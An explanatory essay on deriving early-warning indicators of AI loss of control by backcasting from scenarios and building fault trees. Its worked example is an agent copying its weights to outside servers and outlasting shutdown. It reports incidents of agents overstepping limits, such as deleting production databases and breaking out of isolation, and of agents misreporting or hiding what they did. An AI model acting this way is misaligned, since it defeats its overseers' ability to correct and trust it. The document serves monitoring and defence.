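# Deriving monitorable indicators by backcasting from AI loss-of-control scenarios

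## Loss of control, precursors and indicators

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. The worry dates from the early days of computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces it to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. It is now a practical concern because developers run AI models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, use other software, and write and run code with only occasional human checks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models already lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess.

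Nobody has yet seen a catastrophic loss of control, but many narratives, some a paragraph long and some book-length, describe how one might happen. Backcasting is a method for trying to derive from such a narrative a list of things that somebody can measure today, early enough to act on. One starts from the catastrophe and reasons backwards to the conditions and events that must have come before it. Most of the difficulty lies in turning those conditions into something observable in a test or a log.

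### Three definitions

The definition of loss of control determines which precursors to look for. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) judge in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that neither the European code nor California's Senate Bill 53 defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control broadly. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo unwanted outcomes. The definition sets no minimum size for the harm.

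Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, works with degrees instead. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 described their outcome concretely enough for anyone to put a price on it. They placed those 12 on two axes: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three degrees came out of this:

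- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers permanent and total harm, such as human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold taken from a 2011 US assessment of national security threats and adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict. None fell below the line, and Stix and colleagues conclude that a deviation is not loss of control. The same cost estimate is used for both axes, so the graph does not distinguish a short disaster from a slow one that costs as much.

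Carlucci and colleagues use a narrower definition because they study AI agents working inside the companies that develop them. They consider control lost when the people in charge can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or society.

An incident from 2025 shows how the choice of definition affects what counts as a precursor. A coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions to change nothing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that it then produced more than 4,000 fictitious user records and wrongly reported that no rollback was possible, which delayed the recovery. On the Institute's definition, the false report is the worrying precursor, because an operator who is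 misinformed about the system cannot undo much. Stix and colleagues class the same event as a deviation. It may be an early warning, but a precursor of bounded loss of control would be more like an agent having the same write access where a deletion could cost billions, such as in the control systems of a power grid.

If the agent had been working on an AI developer's own code, the first consideration under the narrower definition would be time. Carlucci and colleagues found a thirty-minute monitoring delay in the public record of how developers supervise their agents. If an agent can delete a database and its backups in five minutes, that delay is itself a precursor that existed before any model misbehaved.

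The time limit is the most useful part of the narrower definition for building an alarm, and it is not specific to AI developers. The general definition keeps the time limit and Apollo's requirement of serious harm, but sets no fixed monetary threshold. It also leaves open whether control can ever be regained. Editions of the international review differ on this point. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", while the 2026 edition requires recovery to be "extremely costly or impossible".

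### From scenario to indication

A scenario is a concrete account of how a loss of control comes about, with an actor, a setting, steps and an end state. A precursor is an event or condition that comes before the end state on at least one path to it. An indicator is a defined observation that would show that a precursor is present or approaching, and an indication is a recorded instance of that observation.

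Suppose a family leaves its house empty in January. In the scenario, the boiler fails, a pipe in the loft freezes and splits, and the water brings down the ceilings. One precursor is a freezing loft. The indicator is a reading below 4 °C on a thermometer beside the pipe, and the family has to choose both the threshold and the thermometer's position before leaving. The indication is the actual reading of 3.1 °C at 2:40 a.m. on Tuesday. The lead time is the period between that reading and the last moment when a neighbour with a key could still save the pipe. If the thermometer writes to a memory card that nobody checks, the indication still occurs but doesn't prevent the damage.

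The same chain applies to an AI system. Suppose an agent on a developer's research cluster copies its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a rented server and continues running there. One precursor is that the agent's account has access to the weight store, and another is an attempt to move the weights. An indicator for the attempt might be any transfer from that store, above a stated size, to an address not on an approved list. A line in the network log recording such a transfer would be the indication. A similar line would appear if an employee were stealing the weights or an engineer had mistyped the destination of a backup, so an indication is evidence for a scenario but rarely proof of it.

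The distinction between indicators and indications comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the developments they would expect to see before a missile launch or an attack, then watched for them. Specialists in cyberattacks later borrowed the practice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who brought the practice to AI, define indicators by the question "What should we watch for?" and indications by the question "What are we seeing happen?"

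Their own indicators are seven broad patterns of behaviour, including deception and scheming. Under the definitions above, these are closer to precursors, because scheming can't be logged directly and somebody still has to decide which observation would reveal it. The list also leaves out the behaviour of the people around AI systems. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, and a recurring finding in their research was that oversight decays as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. That decay is also a precursor, and one indicator for it could be the average time a reviewer spends before approving an agent's change.

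### Four kinds of precursor

*International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts its evidence in nearly the same way, into means, motive and opportunity. For monitoring, it is useful to add a fourth heading, the record of what systems have already done.

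Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do under ideal conditions with the best prompting and ample resources, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do in real use. Capability alone is a limited guide to how a system will behave. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* and found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in simulated loss-of-control scenarios. They attribute this to a difference in how well the two models evaded monitoring.

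The surroundings include everything that the system's owners decide. Stix and colleagues divide them into the deployment context (the task and the place), affordances (the resources and opportunities to act that are available to the system) and permissions (what the system may do with them). For instance, an agent may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post. These precursors are often the easiest to change. Stix and colleagues recommend starting with them because researchers do not agree on which capabilities, at what level, would suffice for a loss of control.

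A model's surroundings can also lead to harm when the model has no bad propensity. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. They interpret this as the system working as designed.

METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It held 44 cases at the last count. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and took some step to hide what it was doing, and in five the concealment could have gone undetected even if the user had looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Past incidents are unusually informative because they show capability, propensity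 and opportunity occurring together, but this evidence arrives later than any other kind.

### Evaluations and telemetry

Evidence about precursors comes from evaluations and telemetry. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Telemetry consists of the records that systems produce while in use, such as access logs, network traffic, transcripts of agents' work, and computing accounts. The table shows what each can reveal, with examples from the copied-weights scenario.

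| Kind of precursor | Example | What an evaluation can show | What telemetry can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It can install and start itself on new hardware | The most direct evidence, though only a minimum | Only the skills it has happened to use |
| What it tends to do | It tries to copy itself when it expects replacement | Its conduct in a staged situation | How often it tries in real work |
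| What its surroundings allow | Its account can read the stored weights | Little, unless the test reproduces the real permissions | Access rights, network routes, speed of human review |
| What it has done | An agent has moved files without permission | Incidents that occur during testing | Incidents in use, if someone keeps and reads the records |

Testers may fail to draw out the worst that a model can do. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, states that the worst behaviour found in a test is a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Propensities are even harder to test, since some models now recognise when they are being tested and may act differently. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 recent studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation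 and autonomous replication, and none of them gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. They add that such evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, researchers cannot responsibly let a model escape to test whether it would.

Telemetry, by contrast, comes from the real setting, but most of it is private. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that a system outside human control might leave in public or semi-public view, but they concede that outsiders cannot see many of the most informative ones, such as developers' internal logs. What outsiders can learn depends on what people choose to report. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs, had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 when Eastern Eye (2026) reported on it. It relies on people posting about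 their experiences on X, and most of the posts came from software developers. The count could rise because systems behave worse, because more agents are in use, or because programmers post more about their experiences.

Test scores and logs work best together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Neither test scores nor logs alone could have supported that conclusion. Outsiders cannot fully check it, because the companies could redact what they had shared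 and could have withdrawn without any announcement.

### Learning from something that has not happened

The best reason to doubt that indicators can be derived this way is that there has been no catastrophic loss of control to learn from. Risks are usually quantified by splitting a threat into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the results, but Carlucci and colleagues found that this method fails at every stage. There is no established way to split the pathways into steps that anyone can quantify, the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control is zero, and tests of propensity are too immature to supply the inputs. The Singapore document calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

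Because no loss-of-control scenario has run its course, an indicator's usefulness can't be measured fully from data. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the scenario is under way than if it is not. Suppose an unexplained transfer out of the weight store turns up on 1% of ordinary days and would turn up on 50% of days during a real attempt at copying. The ratio is 50, which makes the transfer a good indicator. The 1% can come from logs, but the 50% has to come from someone's judgement. If the true figure were 2%, the ratio would be only 2 and the indicator would be nearly worthless.

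Simulation can fill part of the gap. Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on 29 tasks, grouped the results into misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three, so a model that scores near zero on any one gets a low total. They then ran 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when an agent reached its harmful objective and a second model monitoring it did not notice. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, but only 0.57 for individual scenarios. Testing the three factors separately can therefore help predict failures, at least in simulation. But some of the correlation comes from the study's design, because the scenarios combine the same traits that the score measures.

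Better evidence has begun to come from real incidents, and it is the strongest reason for trying to derive indicators. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed real incident they could check their methods against. The next month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) sent investigators to OpenAI to reconstruct what the agents had done. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, analysts rated this and other incidents of that summer at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the mechanisms of control have fundamentally failed.

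A partial case of this sort provides a timestamped sequence of real steps. An analyst can run a scenario-derived indicator over the records to see whether it would have triggered, and how long before the damage. This works only for the steps the agents actually took. No log shows what would follow a permanent loss of containment, so for those steps analysts must still rely on the scenario alone.

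## Working backwards from a stated catastrophe

For steps that no real incident has reached, indicators can only be as good as the scenario behind them and the reasoning that leads back from it. Backcasting gives that reasoning a fixed procedure. Analysts choose an end state and a date for it, then ask what must have been true just before. They repeat the question, moving further back each time, until they reach conditions they can check today. Where more than one earlier condition would have been enough, they mark a branch and trace each path back.

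Huang and colleagues point out that most studies of sabotage, deception or deliberate underperformance look at each behaviour separately. This leaves open which combination of these behaviours would mean that a system is approaching loss of control, and which is just a failure in one particular test. Working backwards from a catastrophe offers a provisional answer, because it puts the warning signs in order and shows what each would make possible.

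### From energy policy to intelligence analysis

Backcasting began in energy policy. In the 1970s, planners usually extrapolated past demand and asked how to supply it. The physicist Amory Lovins instead described an energy system that a country might want and worked backwards from it. In *Energy backcasting* (1982), John Robinson developed this into a six-step method and named it. The steps are to determine the objectives, set specific goals and constraints, describe the present system, specify the outside variables, build the scenarios and examine their impacts. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed the method for changes that take 20 to 100 years.

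*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) works backwards from a 2050 in which Denmark's Region of Zealand runs entirely on its own renewable energy. Demand was 96 petajoules in 2008, and they projected that it would reach 187 by 2050 without intervention. Local renewable sources could supply about 129. Every path to the end state therefore has to include large energy savings, which they thought could bring demand down to 75. We can identify these savings as a necessary condition without predicting whether Zealand will make them, and energy demand is easy to monitor.

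Robinson, as quoted by Damsø and colleagues, was concerned with "how desirable futures can be attained". Backcasting can also start from an undesirable endpoint, as Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) acknowledge in *Consolidating backcasting*. A planner needs to find only one feasible path to a good future, but someone who wants to prevent a bad one has to look for all the paths to it, because an alarm on one path won't go off if events take another. A precursor that lies on every path, as the savings do in Zealand, is therefore far more useful than one that lies on a single path.

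Intelligence analysts use a close counterpart to backcasting, the "What if?" exercise, which usually starts from an unwanted event. They assume that the event has happened and then explain how. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* includes the exercise among its techniques for challenging settled opinion. *The Catastrophe Method* (Oleson, 2015) applies it to threats that nobody has yet detected. Since the threat is unknown, the analyst starts by defining a catastrophe that the country could not tolerate. The analyst then brainstorms ways it could have come about, finds indicators for the most plausible ones, ranks them and reviews the indicators periodically.

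Oleson also recommends negative indicators, which are observations that would show that nobody is developing the means for a scenario. For an AI developer, one might be an access review that finds that no agent account can read the stored weights. Such a finding lets the analyst set the scenario aside for a while, which matters when there are many scenarios and few people to watch for them.

### Making a scenario testable

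Most published stories about loss of control are too vague to derive indicators from. For example, no one could tell from any record whether "AI escapes" had come true. A usable scenario specifies the actor, its access, the end state, how long that state lasts and what people do about it.

The first thing to specify is the actor. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which a person directs the AI as a tool, from loss of control, in which the AI system is itself the threat actor, so far as that term fits. The sentence becomes: "A coding agent that an AI developer uses internally escapes, although no person told it to." Without the last clause, the scenario would also cover an employee who used the agent to steal the weights, and some of the indicators would concern the employee.

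The next detail to specify is the agent's access. An agent whose account can read the stored weights and rent outside servers needs fewer steps than one that must first obtain those permissions. Leaving access out of the scenario hides the precursors that the developer can change most easily.

The analyst then has to replace "escapes" with an end state that an outsider could confirm, such as copies of the model running on servers that the developer can't shut down. Copies that only kept running might do little damage, so to make the end state a catastrophe, the scenario also has them break into hospital networks and disrupt treatment.

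Whether the event is a catastrophe also depends on how long it lasts. Oleson gives the example of the Northeast Blackout of 1965, which covered a large and populous area of the United States but was only a minor disruption because it lasted at most twelve hours in any one place. A blackout of several weeks would be much more serious, and far fewer adversaries could cause one. Raising the duration threshold therefore shortens the list of threats to look for, but setting it too low again leaves too many. Thirty days is a reasonable threshold for the copied model, though it is a judgement.

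Writers most often forget the human response. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a study of accidents in control systems with AI components, takes from research on global catastrophes the point that one needs to understand how prevention and mitigation might fail. If nobody in the story does anything for a month, it gives no idea of how much time a real warning would have bought. The full version might read:

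> By 31 December 2027, a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally has started copies of its model on rented servers. No person told it to do this, and it used access to the stored weights that it already had. The developer notices on the third day, closes the agent's account and asks the hosting companies to shut the servers down, but new copies start faster than the companies respond. After thirty days some copies are still running, and they have disrupted treatment at several hospitals.

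Two people with the full records could now agree on whether this had happened, and they could work backwards from it. For copies to survive until the thirtieth day, starting a new one must have been quicker than getting an old one shut down. Before that, the copies must have had suitable hardware and a way to pay for it. Earlier still, the weights must have left the developer's network, so the agent's account must have had permission to read them and a route out of the network. The developer can check that permission and that route today. The money for hardware could have come from the developer's own account, from theft or from a person the agent persuaded, and engineers would draw these alternatives as branches of a fault tree.

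### Scenarios that differ in mechanism

Even a well-written scenario yields indicators for only one family of paths. Oleson advises analysts to be as exhaustive as possible and not to settle on a single attractive story. The scenarios also need to follow different paths, because ten versions of the copied-model scenario set at different companies would mostly repeat the same indicators.

Huber (2025), a former FBI intelligence analyst, uses a grid to produce varied scenarios. In an example about terrorism, the two variables are how organised and how technically skilled the attackers are, which gives four combinations. A large, unskilled group is likely to make mistakes that the police can notice, whereas a skilled person working alone may give almost no warning. For loss of control, one variable could be whether the system leaves the developer's computers, and the other whether it acts alone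 or with other agents. A model that copies itself to outside computers and an agent that quietly sabotages safety research fall into different cells and share few indicators. An indicator that appears in several cells is a good candidate to monitor first.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) characterizes catastrophic AI risks using seven variables, including intent, the number of agents and whether causation is linear. It then models a pathway from hazard to event to consequence for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control have very little in common.

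| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A superintelligent AI | AIs with general capabilities |
| Event | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |
| Agents involved | One | Many |
| Causal path | Linear | Non-linear |
| Historical comparison | The 1973 coup in Chile | The 2010 "flash crash" in US shares |

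Chin took the sudden pathway from a work of fiction and concedes that some readers may find it unrealistic. The pathway has few monitorable stages between the hazard and extinction, and Chin places most of the protection before the hazard exists, for example by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. A developer could at least try to measure that level. The six models cover one scenario per risk and give no probabilities, so they are more useful as templates than as a source of indicators.

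Gradual loss of control is harder to backcast from because no single event marks its start. The flash crash, for example, erased almost $1 trillion of market value, and prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour. But the move to automated high-frequency trading that made it possible had taken years, and nobody could name the day it became dangerous.

An analyst can still work backwards from such a case by using levels instead of events. Suppose that by 2032 a hospital group can no longer correct or switch off the AI agents that schedule its operations without endangering patients. Shortly before that, too few staff must have been able to draw up a schedule by hand. Some years earlier, managers had probably stopped overruling the agents. The hospital could start recording now what share of schedules a person changes, but somebody has to decide how low is too low. Safety engineers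 have separate methods for this kind of slow organisational decline.

### Canaries

A backward analysis soon produces more precursors than anyone can watch. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to choose which ones to use as early warning signs, or "canaries". They first ask experts for the milestones on the way to some major event. Each expert should be asked only about what they know, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of today's methods, and each limit becomes a milestone that AI has yet to pass. The experts then draw a causal map together, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first allows further progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that block every milestone behind them.

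They tried this on the arrival of AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant mental tasks, using interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields. Three candidates emerged:

- representations that keep the separate features of an input apart, so that a system can recombine them
- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, reuse it and revise it
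- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as intentions

Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed experts but drew the map themselves, so the experts never got to dispute its arrows. The candidate canaries are precursors rather than indicators, since nobody specified which score on which test would show that a model had flexible memory. They also cover only AI capabilities, one of the four kinds of precursor. The method depends on a time lag between a canary and whatever it makes possible, and Cremer and Whittlestone admit that the lag could be very short. They argued that only a record of the method's predictions could show how accurate it is. AI has advanced enough since 2021 for somebody to check the map against what happened.

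The selection rule is useful even if the map is wrong. Applied to loss of control, it favours precursors that enable many others. Unread logs are a good example, because a model can more easily copy itself, sabotage research or coordinate with other agents when nobody checks them.

### Why detailed stories mislead

Following all this advice makes a scenario more detailed, and detail distorts people's sense of probability. Adding a condition to a scenario can't make it more probable, since A and B can't happen together more often than A happens. Yet added conditions often make the scenario easier to believe.

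The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters and planners for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would occur. The first group's average (a geometric mean) was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the average estimate for both events together was more than three times the estimate for the suspension alone.

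Simply imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. In an experiment that John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Experts are also susceptible. Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after experts worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

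These results count against Huber's claim that "What if?" analysis reduces cognitive bias by directing attention to the steps before an event instead of its consequences. The method may well counter the habit of dismissing unlikely events. But an analyst who has spent a week explaining how a model escaped is in much the same position as Carroll's participants, and will probably overestimate the chance of an escape.

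Defenders of the method can reply that a scenario used to find precursors need not be probable as a whole. Suppose the copied-model scenario has five steps, each with even odds once the previous one has happened. The full sequence has a probability of about 3%, but the first step has a probability of 50%. A precursor is at least as probable as any scenario that contains it, and if several scenarios share it, it is at least as probable as the chance that any of them happens. Oleson makes the related point that the threat that first suggests a catastrophe to an analyst can lead to a useful hypothesis even if the threat later proves impractical. Kishita and colleagues go further and say that backcasting is not prediction at all, because people use it when the future in question would require a break with current trends.

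The reply works for finding precursors if each step is possible. It does not help with deciding how much to spend on monitoring them, because that requires probabilities. A vivid scenario can also distort the estimate behind a likelihood ratio. Someone who has just written that the agent sends the weights out in one large transfer will tend to assume that a real attempt would look the same, and will overrate an indicator that detects large transfers. An estimate from someone who knows the network and has not read the scenario is safer.

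## Breaking the scenario into a fault tree

In the copied-model scenario, some conditions must all hold, while others are alternatives, such as the different ways of paying for servers. A fault tree shows which are which. The unwanted event, which engineers call the top event, is connected by gates to the smaller events below it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to produce the one above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

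The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first broad use of fault trees on a system as complex as a nuclear power plant. NASA took longer to accept the method. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency avoided quantifying risk until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The leading guide for both industries has been the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

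### A small tree with invented numbers

The top event, T, is "a copy of the model runs outside control for 30 days". This leaves out the damage to hospitals, which would need another branch. All the probabilities below are invented.

- T: a copy runs outside control for 30 days (A AND B AND C)
  - A: the weights leave the developer's network (A1 OR A2)
    - A1: the agent sends them out through its own account (0.02)
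    - A2: the agent sends them out through somebody else's account (0.01)
  - B: the agent can find computing power (B1 OR B2)
    - B1: it can rent servers with the developer's money (0.3)
    - B2: it can persuade a person to supply servers (0.2)
  - C: shutdown fails (0.25)

The figures cover one year. A1 and A2 are things the agent might do in that year, while B1, B2 and C describe what would be possible, or would go wrong, if it did.

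If the events are independent, the probability of an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it. For an OR gate, one multiplies the chances that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from one:

P(A) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298

P(B) = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

P(T) = 0.0298 × 0.44 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0033

That is about 1 in 300. Adding the probabilities under an OR gate double-counts the cases where both events happen. This hardly matters for A, where the sum is 0.03, but it would raise B to 0.5.

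The ordinary AND gate ignores the order of events. Engineers also use a "priority AND" gate, which requires its inputs to occur in sequence, but it doesn't record how much time passes between them. A fault tree can therefore show that the weights must leave before a copy can run elsewhere, without showing whether the developer has an hour or a month to react. The analyst has to estimate the lead time and write it beside each event.

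### When to stop dividing

Teaching slides from the University of Nottingham define a basic event, the lowest level of a fault tree, as one for which failure and repair data are available. An engineer can stop subdividing at a pump failure because there are records of how often pumps fail. Nobody has comparable records of how often AI agents persuade people to lend them servers, so an analyst of loss of control who followed this rule would never reach a stopping point.

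For monitoring, a workable substitute is to stop dividing an event once somebody can name the test or record that would show whether it has happened. A1 needs one more level under that rule. For the agent to send the weights out through its own account, the account must have permission to read them, the network must let a large transfer through, and the agent must try. An access review shows whether the account has permission, a test transfer shows whether the network would let the weights through, and the logs should show an attempt. Dividing the attempt again, according to whether the agent wants to avoid replacement or has misread an instruction, would give two events that are very hard to tell apart in a log and would require two guesses about probability instead of one.

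The permission is unusual because it either exists or doesn't, a condition that fault trees represent with a symbol called a house event. If the access review finds that no agent account can read the weights, A1 becomes impossible and T drops from 0.0033 to 0.0011. This drop measures the value of the negative indicators that Oleson recommends.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if taking out any one event would stop it from doing so. A1, B1, B2 and C together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the agent needs only one source of servers. The example tree has four minimal cut sets:

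- A1, B1, C: the agent uses its own account, rents servers with the developer's money and survives the shutdown (0.0015)
- A1, B2, C: the agent uses its own account, persuades a person to supply servers and survives the shutdown (0.0010)
- A2, B1, C: the agent uses somebody else's account, rents servers with the developer's money and survives the shutdown (0.00075)
- A2, B2, C: the agent uses somebody else's account, persuades a person to supply servers and survives the shutdown (0.0005)

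The cut sets' probabilities add up to 0.00375, slightly more than T, because the cut sets overlap. Each contains three events, so no single failure can cause the top event. If a cut set had contained only one event, the developer would have had to deal with that event first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), a review from the non-profit SaferAI, suggests using minimal cut sets this way to decide which paths to quantify and block first.

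The list also shows whether a set of alarms covers every path. Suppose the developer can run only two alarms and puts them on the likeliest way for the weights to leave (A1) and the likeliest source of servers (B1). An agent that used someone else's account and persuaded a person to supply the servers would trigger neither. Alarms on A1 and A2 would cover all four paths, even though A2 is the least likely event in the tree.

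### Ranking the events

A real tree may have hundreds of basic events, so engineers calculate how important each one is. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* names two measures as the common ones and cautions that different measures give different insights.

The first, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of T's probability that involves a given event. *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure*, a help page from the software company PTC, defines it as the probability that at least one cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the probability of the top event. For A1 this is (0.02 × 0.44 × 0.25) ÷ 0.00328, or about 67%. For C it is 100%, because every cut set contains the failed shutdown.

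The second, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which T rises if the event is certain. It goes back at least to *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983). If A1 is certain, T becomes 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11, which is 34 times its original value. If C is certain, T becomes 0.0298 × 0.44 = 0.013, which is only four times its original value.

| Event | Probability | Share of T that passes through it | Factor by which T rises if it is certain |
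|---|---|---|---|
| A1: weights leave through the agent's own account | 0.02 | 67% | 34 |
| A2: weights leave through somebody else's account | 0.01 | 34% | 34 |
| B1: servers rented with the developer's money | 0.3 | 68% | 2.3 |
| B2: servers from a person the agent persuades | 0.2 | 45% | 2.3 |
| C: shutdown fails | 0.25 | 100% | 4 |

An event with a high share is a good target for prevention. Halving the chance that shutdown fails (C) would halve T, whereas halving A1 would cut T by only a third. But a failed shutdown is a poor warning sign, because the developer would discover it only when trying to stop a copy that was already running. The developer can monitor C better by rehearsing the shutdown regularly and recording how often it works.

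An event with a high factor is a good place for an alarm. The top event has a probability of about 1 in 300 before the weights leave through the agent's own account and about 1 in 9 afterwards, when there may still be time to act. A2 should have the same alarm although it is half as likely, because losing the weights is equally serious whichever account they leave through. A developer who ranked events only by their share would mistakenly put an alarm on B1 before A2. In practice, an alarm is weaker evidence than these factors suggest, because it can also go off for innocent reasons.

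### One cause behind several events

All of these calculations assume that the events are independent, and in an AI system they probably aren't. A model capable enough to get its weights past the network controls is also more likely to find servers to run on and to avoid being shut down.

Engineers learned about this problem from accidents. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes one at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the electrical cables for several safety systems ran too close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. If each system had independently had a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action, the chance of losing all five at once would have been 1 in 10 billion.

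The example tree can show how large the effect might be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's new model is strong. For a strong model, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. To leave the overall averages at 0.0298, 0.44 and 0.25, the probabilities for an ordinary model must then be about 0.011, 0.39 and 0.19. The probability of T is now a weighted average of the two cases:

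P(T) = 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) + 0.9 × (0.011 × 0.39 × 0.19) ≈ 0.015

This is about 4.6 times the earlier result, although every event has the same average probability as before. About 95% of the new result comes from the strong model. An analyst who checked each branch of the original tree separately against good data would find no errors and would still badly underestimate the risk.

The dependence also changes how much each safeguard helps. In the original tree, a shutdown procedure cuts the probability of the top event by 75%. With the strong model included, the reduction is only about 31%, because the procedure tends to fail in the cases where the developer needs it.

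A test that could reliably tell whether the model is strong would be more useful than most of the alarms inside the tree, because the top event has a probability of about 14% if the model is strong and less than 0.1% if it isn't. But "the model is strong" does not appear in the tree. To find shared causes like this, analysts should go through the basic events and ask what single fact would make several of them more likely.

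Touzet and colleagues recommend two ways of including such facts in the calculation. A Bayesian network adds the common cause as a node with arrows to every event it affects, and each event has a separate probability for each state of the cause. The strong-model calculation is a very small Bayesian network. A copula describes how strongly events tend to occur together but not why, which helps when the analyst suspects a link but can't explain it. Both methods need additional estimates, and Touzet and colleagues note that the causal structure of a Bayesian network is a strong assumption that is hard to validate fully.

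### Fault trees for AI catastrophes

The best-known fault tree for loss of control predates today's AI agents. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then seizes control. Their tree has six conditions near the top, joined by AND gates:

- an AI can in principle become superintelligent by improving itself
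- people build a first system capable of doing so
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

Barrett and Baum expected a fault tree to show which short-term and medium-term precursors to monitor. The upper level is of limited help because the first condition is a fact about the world that logs can't record, and the last two might only become clear when it is too late. The lower levels are more useful. For example, one way to build the first system is to emulate a whole human brain, which they divide into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation. An observer could follow progress on each step.

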